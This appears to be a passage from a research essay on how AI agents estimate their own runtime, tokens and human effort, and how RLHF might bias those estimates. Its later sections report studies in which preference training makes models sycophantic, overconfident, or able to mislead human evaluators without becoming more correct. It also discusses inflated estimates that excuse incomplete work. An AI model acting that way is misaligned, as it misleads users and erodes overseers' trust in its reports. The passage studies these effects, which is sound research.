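Garikaparthi also varied GPT-5's reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5 overestimated its runtime by a median factor of 7.8 at the minimal setting and 3.8 at the high one. Garikaparthi attributes the smaller error to GPT-5 taking longer at the high setting, which brought its runtime closer to a forecast suited to a person. For the same reason, a slow agent could look better calibrated than a fast one, as with Fable and Sol.

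Qwen's results are harder to interpret. With its reasoning mode on, the model wrote three to five times as much, and its median ratio of forecast to actual runtime fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concludes that the model ignores its own reasoning time. But if its forecasts had stayed the same while its runtime at least tripled, the ratio should have fallen to about 0.26 or lower. The forecasts probably rose too, but by less than the runtime did.

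In another experiment, models predicted which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right on random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then built 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the harder-sounding task finishes sooner. For example, writing FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while a task about swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds.

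GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 of those 11 pairs. Random guessing would score that low or lower about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi takes this as evidence that the model judges duration by how difficult a task sounds. That seems plausible, but 11 pairs is a small sample, and the other three models scored close to half. If all four models guessed at random, at least one would do this badly about one time in eight. Four of the pairs also differed in runtime by less than 8%, and in one of those the harder-sounding task was slightly slower on average.

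These results fit with the ProgramBench study. Models can usually order tasks by length when the lengths differ greatly, but they do poorly when the lengths are similar or when a task's difficulty is a misleading guide to its length.

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six jobs that needed tools, such as building a web page or cleaning up old code. GPT-5 finished all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, but had forecast 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o succeeded on only two. It ran for just over ten minutes on four of the jobs, and three of its forecasts for those four were too low. The near-identical runtimes suggest that a time limit ended these runs. An agent can therefore overestimate the time it needs for jobs it completes and still underestimate how long it will run when it gets stuck.

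Feedback seemed to make GPT-5's forecasts more accurate. After it was told that it had overestimated one task by a factor of 4.2, its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3. But the forecasts before and after covered different tasks, with only five in each group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

### Whose time the model estimates

As described earlier, Fable 5 and Sol estimated that a professional would take three to four times as long as they would, so they weren't simply repeating their estimates of human effort when asked about themselves. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates by only 3%, so the gap isn't just sensitivity to wording.

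Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that the models explained their estimates differently for a person than for themselves. When asked about a person, the models occasionally named the programmer who had originally written the software. When asked about themselves, they listed the steps of the work and never mentioned being AI agents. Both models also estimated that they would be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent".

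The three- to fourfold gap shows that the models adjust for being faster than people, but not that they adjust by the right amount. In the main test, Sol's forecasts for itself were about three times its actual runtime. If its estimates for a professional on those tasks were three times its forecasts for itself, they would be about nine times its actual runtime, and Sol would have needed to divide them by nine, not three, to forecast its runtime correctly. This holds whether or not the human estimates are accurate, and the evidence on human effort suggests that they may well be too high.

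The size of the gap also depends on the task. On short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person, while on long ones the predicted advantage grew to roughly tenfold. This could help explain why forecasts for short tasks are the furthest off. A model can write a paragraph in seconds, so a forecast that gives it no advantage over a human writer will be many times too long. The main exception was OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, where both models predicted that a human expert would be faster.

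### Estimates after the work

Looking back should be easier than forecasting, and it is, provided the agent can find out the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked the agents how long they had spent, removing information in stages:

- The agent had its finished session, its usual tools and a tool that reported elapsed time.
- It had the session and its usual tools.
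- It had the session but no tools.
- The model received a reconstructed transcript of the work, including its reasoning.
- The model received a transcript without its reasoning, timestamps or other time cues.

With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They got only slightly worse over the next three stages, because an ordinary transcript contains many clues about time. Test programs print how many seconds they took, and file listings show when the agent created each file. Many agents searched their own transcripts for these clues.

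Removing the clues raised Sol's typical deviation from 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from ten science questions. Without those, the deviations were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so the models could still make reasonable estimates for longer work from what they had done.

The models also differed in how often they gave an estimate when first asked. Without time cues, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable gave no number at first 8 times. Sol always gave a number when first asked, though its numbers were the least accurate.

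A model has no internal clock, so without time cues it must infer a run's duration from the work itself. The length of the transcript is a good guide. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, the number of visible events in a session had a log correlation with runtime of 0.91 for Claude Code and 0.52 for Codex. The agents' own reports of runtime had slightly lower correlations, at 0.86 and 0.48. A program that counts events could rank runs by length about as well as the agents did.

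Older models estimated their own runtime poorly even on short tasks. When Garikaparthi gave them no timing information, GPT-4o reported 42 seconds for responses that took 8, and GPT-5 reported 32 seconds for responses that took 19. After its ten-minute runs, GPT-4o underestimated instead, reporting about 30 seconds.

### Forecasts of tokens are too low

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents underestimated the other resources they would need, in contrast to their overestimates of runtime. The researchers recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for information, coding issues and a simulated warehouse business. They then replayed each run up to a given turn, showed the model its usage so far and its total budget, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range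 or declare the task impossible. The budget was in tokens for every task except the warehouse, where it covered money, storage space and simulated weeks.

In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models more often underestimated than overestimated what they still needed. Few of their ranges were accurate. On the coding issues, even the best model's ranges contained the true figure only 44% of the time.

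Asking in the middle of a run does not seem to have caused the difference. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues asked for a single figure before the model started on the puzzles and search questions, and those forecasts were usually too low as well. Bai and colleagues also asked before the start, and their agents could inspect the code first. All eight models still tended to underestimate their token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

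Differences in reasoning effort are unlikely to explain the conflict. Lin and colleagues ran their models with little or no extra reasoning, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used the maximum. Less reasoning makes runs shorter, which should make overestimates more common, as it did with GPT-5 in Garikaparthi's experiment.

The stated budget could explain some of the low estimates. A model that predicts it can still finish has to give a range within the remaining budget, so the range will be too low if the run goes over. The agents in the 222-task test had no such limit.

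Failed runs probably contribute too. On runs that eventually failed, the models in Lin and colleagues' study still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved, and that in the runs that used the most tokens, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. An agent that forecasts a smooth run won't account for the failure or the extra tokens.

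The most important difference may be whether the agent forecasts tokens or time. Suppose an agent forecasts that it will write 10,000 tokens and take 20 minutes. It actually writes 20,000 tokens at about 80 per second, the speed Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable, so the writing takes just over 4 minutes. If its tools add little time, the agent has underestimated its tokens by half and overestimated its runtime almost fivefold, because it assumed it would write at about a tenth of its real speed.

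Most of an agent's tokens also come from reading, since it rereads the growing session history at every step. Reading adds to the cost but takes much less time than writing the same number of tokens. A direct test would ask the same agent to forecast both tokens and minutes on the same tasks. Until someone runs one, it's reasonable to expect an agent to finish sooner than it forecasts, but not to cost less.

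## Causes of error that need no reward

Models could make many of these errors even if no rater had ever scored an estimate. They learn about durations from text about people, lack information about their own speed, and often lack basic facts about the task. The question may also be unclear about whose time to estimate, or include a number that biases the estimate towards it. These causes would produce different patterns of error, so the measurements can partly separate them.

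### Human durations in the training text

Most durations in a model's training text probably describe people's work. A model that repeats them when asked about its own runtime will overestimate by however much faster it is than a person. The error should be largest where the model's speed advantage is largest, and disappear when the question is how long a person would take.

Garikaparthi found that models gave human-scale forecasts for tasks lasting seconds, which fits this explanation. But the copying can only be partial, because Fable 5 and Sol estimated that they would be three to four times faster than a professional.

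Copying doesn't easily explain why models also overestimate human effort. It could only do so if the durations in the text were too long, which the planning fallacy makes unlikely for forecasts. Durations in accounts of finished work may skew long, since people are more likely to blog about a database migration that took two weeks than one that took ten minutes. This is a guess, and checking it would require comparing a large sample of written durations with how long the work took.

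Models may also copy people's preference for round numbers. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, developers' estimates tend to settle on 1, 2, 4 and 7 hours. A model with the same habit would rarely estimate less than an hour, so it would overestimate the time for small fixes. The habit would matter much less for large projects.

### No clock and no known speed

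A model can learn how long people take from its training text, and software can give it the current time. But as Garikaparthi points out, it has no direct access to how fast it generates text or how much time has passed while it does so. Writing 200 tokens of code from the same prompt might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some companies also offer the same model at more than one speed.

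The software around the model also affects how long a run takes. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Fable 5.1 from Claude Code to Codex, its runs took a median of 1.7 times as long on the same tasks with the same requested durations. The Codex runs also went through a different provider, which may account for some of the change. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is accurate in one set-up can be badly wrong in another.

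A wrong assumption about speed should produce roughly the same proportional error at every task length. If a model's forecast is based on writing 20 tokens per second and the model really writes 80, the forecast of writing time will be four times too long for both a short function and a whole program, so the compression exponent stays at 1. Sol's runtime forecasts roughly fit this pattern, since they were about three times too long across the whole range. The error might instead come from overestimating the amount of work threefold, because Sol often stops early.

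A model that doesn't know its own speed could guess too slow or too fast, so the overestimates need a second cause, such as human durations in the training text. A direct test would run the same model at two speeds. If the model can't detect the difference, its forecasts should stay the same while the runtimes change. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest testing whether agents estimate better on much faster hardware or when told their generation speed.

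None of this applies to human effort, because a person's working time doesn't depend on how fast the model runs.

### Missing context

Suppose a third of the tickets titled "Fix login error" take 15 minutes, a third take an hour and a third take four hours, and nothing in the text distinguishes them. The best estimate for each ticket is then an hour. Even though the forecaster has made no mistake, that estimate is four times the time needed for the quick fixes and a quarter of the time needed for the slow ones.

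Real tickets usually contain some information about their length. Let x be the logarithm of a task's actual time. Before reading the ticket, the forecaster knows that the logs of such tasks' times centre on m with variance τ². Reading it provides a noisy cue s, which equals x plus an error with variance σ². If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate of x is an average of m and s, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

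best estimate = (m/τ² + s/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = m + b(s − m)

where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The value of b ranges from 0, when the cue is worthless and every task gets the same estimate, to 1, when the cue is perfect and the forecaster follows it completely. Values in between pull the estimate towards the centre, which statisticians call shrinkage.

With a centre of 60 minutes and b = 0.5, a 5-minute task typically gets an estimate of 60 × (5/60)^0.5, or 17 minutes. A 12-hour task gets about 3.5 hours. People also overestimate short time intervals and underestimate long ones, a pattern called Vierordt's law.

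The compression exponent of this ideal forecaster is b. The cue rises one for one with the log of the actual time on average, and the estimate moves by b times as much. The squared log correlation r² is also b, because both equal the share of the cue's variance that comes from real differences between tasks. The ideal forecaster therefore satisfies

compression exponent = b = r²

Claude's estimates for the JIRA tickets had a log correlation of 0.46, and even an ideal forecaster with that correlation would have an exponent of only about 0.21. If that forecaster's estimates were centred on 60 minutes, it would typically estimate 36 minutes for a 5-minute task and 100 minutes for a 12-hour one. The developers' correlation of 0.67 implies an exponent of 0.45, so Claude's estimates would be expected to be more compressed than theirs, and Anthropic found that they were.

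### Compression and miscalibration

A compressed set of estimates can still be well calibrated, meaning that tasks given a particular estimate take that long on average. In the login example, every ticket gets an estimate of one hour, so the compression exponent is zero, but the estimates are calibrated because the geometric mean of the actual times is also one hour.

Testing for calibration requires grouping tasks by their estimates. For example, someone could collect all the tickets that Claude estimated at about two hours and check whether they took two hours on average. Grouping by actual time instead makes even an ideal forecaster appear to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, because the shortest tasks include many that looked longer than they were.

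The same test can use a fitted line, with the actual times and the estimates swapped:

calibration slope = r × (standard deviation of log actual times ÷ standard deviation of log estimates)

This slope should be 1, which for Claude would require its estimates to vary 0.46 times as widely as the tracked times on the log scale. Claude gives too much weight to the differences between tickets if its estimates vary more than that, and too little if they vary less. Anthropic's finding of compression doesn't show which is the case, because it depends on sorting the tickets by actual time.

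The distinction also affects how to interpret the fourfold gap between Claude's estimates for management and food preparation tasks. If the compression comes only from missing details, and Claude recognises each task's occupation, its errors on quick and slow tasks should roughly cancel within each occupation. The gap could then be about right rather than understated.

Stretching estimates simply because they are compressed would therefore be a mistake. For the ideal forecaster with b = 0.5, stretching them until the compression exponent reached 1 would double the variance of the errors.

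### Short tasks and skewed durations

Shrinkage by itself doesn't make estimates too high on average. It does so when the tasks are shorter than the forecaster expects:

bias factor = (expected centre ÷ typical actual time)^(1 − b)

Suppose a model's estimates centre on an hour, but a user mostly asks for fixes that take 15 minutes. The estimates will average twice the actual times if b = 0.5, and three times if b = 0.21. The model might be calibrated across all software work and still overestimate nearly everything this user gives it. It will also tend to overestimate on a test made up mostly of short tasks.

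Estimates can also look too high because they are means instead of medians. Durations are skewed, since a one-hour job can run ten hours over but can't finish more than an hour early. For the login tickets, the median is 60 minutes but the ordinary mean is 105. A forecaster who estimated 105 minutes for every ticket would have a bias factor of 1.75, yet those estimates would add up to the right total for a large batch. The mean is better for a budget, and the median is better for someone asking when a job will probably finish.

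If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on the log scale, with variance v, then

mean = median × e^(v/2)

If about two thirds of a task's possible durations fall within a factor of three of the median, the mean is 1.8 times the median. This ratio is the same for short and long tasks if their durations are equally uncertain, so a model that reports means can exceed the median by a constant factor.

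Reporting means doesn't explain the differences between the agents in the 222-task test, however. Their forecasts had similar scatter once their average bias was removed. If that scatter reflects how uncertain they were, reporting means would give a bias factor of about 2 for Fable 5.1 and Sol, and 2.3 for Astra. The measured factors were 1.3 for Fable, 3 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

Shrinkage explains Sol's errors even less well. With an exponent of 0.89, it would produce a threefold overestimate only by pulling estimates toward an expected duration more than 20,000 times the typical runtime. Sol's median runtime was 6 minutes, so that expected duration would be about three months.

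Missing context could also explain the compressed estimates that Liu and colleagues found for GitHub issues, but it doesn't explain why the estimates for the security puzzles were consistently too high.

### An unclear reference person

If a newcomer takes five times as long as the maintainer on every task, assuming the wrong person is doing the work makes every estimate wrong by a factor of five. This error doesn't change the compression exponent or the log correlation, so it looks very different from the effect of missing context.

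Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern when it asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate human effort for 7,524 merged pull requests (code changes that a project has accepted) from the public Codex repository. The models largely agreed about which changes were bigger, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between their estimates. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so at least one model must have been wrong by a factor of 1.6 or more, whatever the true time was.

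The prompt specified one experienced engineer who already knew the codebase and worked alone without AI, and it excluded meetings and waiting for reviews. The three models' estimates may still have reflected different assumptions about how fast such an engineer works. A detailed prompt helps define the right answer, but it doesn't include the engineer's speed.

Missing context can't easily explain why the three models in Epoch's study disagreed, because they all received the same material. Extra reasoning, which Epoch tested on 20 pull requests, changed the median estimate by only about 10%. Adding file-reading tools and the complete code change then produced a median change of zero. The models had already seen much of the finished work, though, so this doesn't show that context is unimportant in general. A forecaster with only a ticket has far more to gain from additional context.

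Epoch also found that 2% of main contributors' working days had more than 24 hours of estimated human effort in the second quarter of 2025, rising to 8% a year later. Overestimating effort by the same factor throughout would inflate both percentages but wouldn't by itself cause the increase.

### Numbers in the prompt

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) tested whether language models do something similar. It repeated, with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a set of experiments that Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik had run on people.

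They took 704 user stories, short descriptions of features that users want, from three open-source projects and grouped them into 88 specifications of eight stories each. In one version of the prompt, they asked how many work hours the whole specification would take. In another, they first asked which stories the developers could complete in a given period and then how much effort the remaining stories would take. The period was one, two or four weeks, counted as 30, 60 or 120 work hours.

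| Model | Median estimate with no period given | With 30 hours | With 60 hours | With 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4,000 h | 150 h | 220 h | 360 h |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,850 h | 150 h | 195 h | 360 h |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 h | 135 h | 180 h | 300 h |

Leaving out the first period's work can't explain a drop from 4,000 hours to 150. In a version that asked for the total effort in both formats, GPT-4's median still fell from 4,000 hours to 270.

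Anchoring probably explains part of the difference. The anchoring index measures its strength by dividing the change in the median estimate by the change in the anchor, and in people it usually lies between 0 and 1. Çalıklı and Alhamed report values between 1.5 and 4, but two of their values for GPT-4 and one for Llama don't match the medians in the table. Calculating the index from those medians gives a range of 1.5 to 2.75.

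Values above 1 are hard to explain if the models only stayed close to the number in the prompt, because the estimates moved by more hours than this anchor did. The models may have counted periods. If a model allots two stories to each period, it will plan four periods for eight stories, however long a period is, and its estimate will grow by four hours for every hour added to the period. The measured values fall between simple anchoring and counting periods, so the models may have done some of both.

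In either case, the estimates lost most of their information about the specification. With the 30-hour period, at least half of GPT-4's and Llama's estimates were exactly 150 hours. An estimate that is the same for most projects is of little use for planning, even if it is close to the average.

The plain question nevertheless seems to have produced the worse figures. Çalıklı and Alhamed describe eight such stories as a normal load for a sprint, the few weeks of work that a software team plans at a time. If they took 4,000 hours, a team would need 33 developers to finish them in a four-week sprint. For one task from the original experiments, a system for ordering dinners at work, software professionals who were asked the plain question gave a median estimate of 220 hours. GPT-4's median was 2,000 hours and Llama's was 1,200, but Gemini's was 160. Çalıklı and Alhamed looked for records of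 the real effort behind their 88 specifications, but found too few to draw a conclusion.

The assigned role also mattered a great deal. The original prompt described the model as a project manager whose company's developers would do the work. When the prompt instead described it as a developer who would do all the work itself, GPT-4's median answer to the plain question fell from 4,000 hours to 800, Llama's from 2,850 to 1,200, and Gemini's from 1,000 to 300. The role and the person doing the work changed together, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Still, this is good evidence that an estimate can change severalfold when it is unclear whose time is being estimated.

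All three models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to these changes. But anyone could test again for anchoring: large numbers in a prompt should raise estimates and small ones should lower them. Anchoring could also affect the studies of model estimates. Anthropic's ticket prompt illustrated the answer format with 0.3, 1.6 and 15 hours, and Epoch's used 0.3, 2.5, 14 and 40. An easy way to check would be to vary those examples and see whether the estimates move towards them.

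### Whether the data are good enough

Shape of Code argues that research on effort estimation with language models is essentially worthless because the data are so poor. To learn to estimate a software task, a model would need a detailed description, the source code before the change, the actual time taken and some account of the developers' skills. Two public datasets, with about 10,000 and 62,000 entries, have descriptions and actual times. Others describe open-source work, so researchers could recover the code, but they include very few actual times. All of these datasets are tiny compared with the code that models learn from.

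Shape of Code also objects that some papers train models on developers' estimates and then measure how closely the models match those estimates. A model could score very well on such a test by copying the developers' mistakes. This is a serious flaw, and METR's comparison of its judge model with staff guesses has a milder version of it.

But measuring errors takes much less data than training a good estimator. If Anthropic's 1,000 tickets were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.46 would run from about 0.41 to 0.51. That is narrow enough to show that Claude's estimates contain some information but leave much of the variation in hours unexplained. The larger worries are that the tracked hours may be inaccurate and that open-source tickets may not resemble other work.

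Some experiments can reveal errors without measuring actual times. If GPT-4's median estimate for the same task is 4,000 hours with one question and 270 with another, at least one estimate must be wrong by a factor of 3.8 or more. For an agent's own runtime, researchers can measure actual times in as many runs as their budget allows.

People's estimates aren't very accurate either. Shape of Code puts 66% of human estimates for tasks of a few hours within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% within a factor of four, so a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.8. Even these figures may overstate people's skill, because always guessing three hours would also work fairly well if most of the tasks take between two and four hours.

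The objection is strongest when researchers try to explain compression. Even an ideal forecaster would give compressed estimates without the code or any information about the developer, so a dataset that lacks both can't show that a model reasons badly about time. It can still show that the model consistently overestimates, provided that the estimates and the recorded times refer to the same kind of worker.

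## What human feedback rewards when raters cannot check the number

Preference training could be another source of error in time estimates if raters tend to pick answers with larger or more confident figures. Researchers have tested most steps of that argument, but almost never on time estimates.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Suppose a coding agent has added a search filter to a website, and a rater compares two versions of its closing summary. The versions are identical except that one says "this would have taken you a day" and the other says "this would have taken you two days". The rater has a few minutes and no record of anyone doing the job by hand, so they can't base their choice on which figure is right.

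The developer fits a reward model to thousands of choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters pick the two-day summary 52.5% of the time, the best fit gives it a score 0.1 higher than the one-day summary's.

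The developer then tunes the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model. The weight λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without a penalty, the model could produce strange text that scores well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this objective to analyse why models agree with users' false beliefs, and the same mathematics applies to durations. The ideal solution reweights the answers that the starting model would already give:

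new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ λ)

With λ = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to the alternative by e (about 2.7). A preference that barely shows in the raters' choices can therefore have a large effect on what the model writes.

### How a slight preference could double an estimate

Suppose the model's typical estimate for a task is 8 hours, and that its answers to the same request vary. On a log scale they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, so about two thirds of them fall between 4 and 16 hours. Let σ² be the variance of log₂(estimate), which is 1 here, and let k be the reward for each doubling of the figure. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre without changing its width, and the shift is

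shift in doublings = k × σ² ÷ λ

With k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the shift is one doubling, so the typical estimate rises from 8 hours to 16. The first doubling adds 0.1 to the reward and 0.05 to the penalty. A second would add another 0.1 to the reward but another 0.15 to the penalty, so the estimate stops at 16 hours.

The table shows how the result depends on the raters and on how much the model's answers vary, with the penalty weight still at 0.1.

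| How often raters pick the doubled figure | Reward per doubling | New estimate if answers vary by a factor of 1.4 | New estimate if answers vary by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.04 | 7.5 h | 6.1 h |
| 50% | 0 | 8 h | 8 h |
| 51% | 0.04 | 8.6 h | 10.6 h |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 9.5 h | 16 h |
| 55% | 0.20 | 11.3 h | 32 h |

The shift is larger when the model's answers to the same request vary more. If a model always answers "8 hours", training has no other answer to favor. Vague requests should therefore lead to more inflation than routine ones. But if answers vary equally at every task length, training multiplies short and long estimates by the same factor and leaves the compression exponent unchanged. In that case, rater approval is a poor explanation for the compressed estimates that Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 gave, although it could explain a constant bias.

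Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, any feature of the answers changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by the penalty weight. Training can therefore raise estimates even when raters don't notice the figures, if larger figures tend to appear alongside something else that raters like.

For example, suppose half of a model's plans include tests and documentation, and the estimates for those plans are twice as long as for the rest. If raters prefer the fuller plans 55% of the time, the ideal solution raises their share from 50% to 88%, and the geometric mean of the estimates rises by 30%. The new estimates could still be as accurate as the old ones, because a plan with tests and documentation takes longer to carry out.

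Real training may raise estimates by much less than these numbers suggest. The formula describes an ideal solution that training algorithms only approximate, and the penalty weight of 0.1 is only illustrative. Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one also has a much smaller effect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, mostly for reasons unrelated to the estimated duration, and still rise by 0.1 each time that duration doubles. Keeping the best of 16 answers would then raise the typical estimate by only about 13%.

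### Praise for finished work and warnings about future work

A rater could easily prefer a large time estimate for finished work and a small one for work that hasn't started. "This would have taken you two weeks" makes the finished work look valuable and the decision to use the agent look wise, and the user loses nothing by believing it. But "This will take two weeks" means a delay and perhaps a bill for the user.

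If so, training on approval would produce exaggerated savings and overly optimistic promises. The agents' forecasts of their own runtime don't fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times too long, even though a user waiting for the work would presumably prefer a shorter one. Users may be pleased when a job finishes early, but a rater who compares two forecasts before the work starts doesn't see when it finishes. The long forecasts are therefore some evidence that other causes, such as human durations in the training text, outweigh any pressure from approval.

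However, a large forecast can serve as an excuse for incomplete work, as in "a full version would take weeks, so here is a simplified one". A rater who believes the forecast may forgive the missing parts.

A model can also make itself look good by giving a high estimate for a person and a low one for itself, as in "an engineer would need two weeks, but I can do it in an hour". Fable 5's estimates for rebuilding LuaJIT fit this pattern, with the time for a person hundreds of times longer than the time for the model. But it gave the two estimates in separate sessions, so it wasn't presenting a contrast to anyone, and the difference in speed may be partly real.

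Most of the measured overestimates of human effort also came from neutral questions, such as Anthropic's ticket prompt. Approval could explain those errors only if a habit learned from writing summaries carries over to neutral questions, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

### Whether people value stated effort

Psychological research supports the idea that a large figure makes work look better. People sometimes judge how good something is by how much effort it took, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. In the original 2004 study, Kruger and colleagues gave people a poem and told half of them that it had taken 4 hours to write and the other half 18. Big Think, an online magazine, reports that the second group rated the poem more highly and thought it was worth more money. A similar experiment with paintings gave the same result.

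The poem is closer to an AI summary, since both are texts with a stated duration, but its result is less reliable. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one attempt to repeat the two experiments. Ziano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the effect for paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results.

The effect also depends on what people already believe about good work. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that people inferred different things from effort depending on whether they had been exposed to the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent. A rater who thinks good engineers work fast might not be impressed by an estimate of two weeks.

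Kruger's participants learned how long the poet had worked, but when an agent says "this would have taken you two weeks", nobody has worked for two weeks. People also don't imagine that an AI has laboured over its output. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, readers typically guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write when the label named a human author, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes when the label named an AI. If raters value effort that someone actually spent, a hypothetical two weeks may do little to raise the agent's ratings. It could still raise them by making the job seem bigger.

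The best evidence from real preference votes comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly chose whether to show a stored answer all at once or generate a new one, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it.

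The 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms won 57% of their decisive votes when they unfolded on the screen and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant versions less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, though the wording was identical. Presentation that carries no information about a text's quality can evidently greatly change how people judge its substance.

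But Chen and colleagues found no detectable gain in votes for answers that arrived slowly because a provider's servers were busy. Their data, from 324,029 conversations, rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. They also describe an older experiment by Buell and Norton that found something similar on simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued the service more when they watched it search, but the number of sites it searched made no difference.

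If stated durations work the same way, raters might like a summary that mentions a saving but not care whether the saving is three days or three weeks. A preference of 1.4 points would correspond to a reward of about 0.056 per doubling, which in the worked case would raise an 8-hour estimate to just under 12 hours instead of 16. The comparison is rough because a real wait annoys people and a hypothetical one does not, and that annoyance may have hidden some credit for effort. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that raters' approval keeps rising with each doubling of a claimed saving.

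### Confident figures

A rater may also reward a confident estimate regardless of its size. "This takes 11 hours" sounds more expert than "somewhere between 4 and 30 hours, depending on the database", even if the range is the more honest answer. A preference for exact figures doesn't by itself make estimates longer, but it could do so slightly if the model replaces the range with its arithmetic midpoint, 17 hours, rather than its geometric midpoint, about 11.

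*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how confidence affects raters. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in simpler or more complex language, and collected ratings of 1,500 outputs. One group of raters scored overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

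Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, which may mean that raters like assertive text or just that good answers tend to sound assertive. The error counts are better evidence that assertiveness affects raters' judgment, because raters missed factual errors in general and missed more when the text was assertive.

In an earlier part of the study, on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues found that a refusal to answer lowered the quality score more than any other error they examined, and much more than factual errors did. This may lead a model to give a number when it has no good basis for one, since "I can't tell how long that would take" can look like a refusal. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

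Reward models appear to learn the same preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, language models gave a wider spread of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high scores after it.

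To test whether the reward model caused the overconfidence, the researchers retrained it to prefer low confidence on bad answers, then used it to tune a language model. This model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than that of a model tuned on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that the ordinary reward model caused at least part of the overconfidence.

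The implications for durations are less clear. In this experiment the more confident answer always contained the larger number, so a reward model that scored larger numbers higher would have made the same choices. Reversing the scale, so that 10 meant "very unsure", would distinguish a preference for confidence from a preference for large numbers. Leng and colleagues also note that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the preference may be a side effect of unfamiliar input.

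These models were small by today's standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but later work has found overconfidence in larger ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on questions of varying difficulty and found that the models' stated confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does. It also changed when the prompt told the model to answer as an expert or a layman, though accuracy stayed the same. Xu and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show whether that training caused the overconfidence.

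### Approval without accuracy

Training can also raise human approval of a model's answers while their accuracy stays about the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They tuned a model for each task, then gave people 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program to judge whether its output was correct. The evaluators earned more for accurate judgments.

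On the questions, where the reward model was trained on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, the share of answers people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points. On the programs, it rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved in either case. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, the share people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% on the questions and by 18.3 points on the programs.

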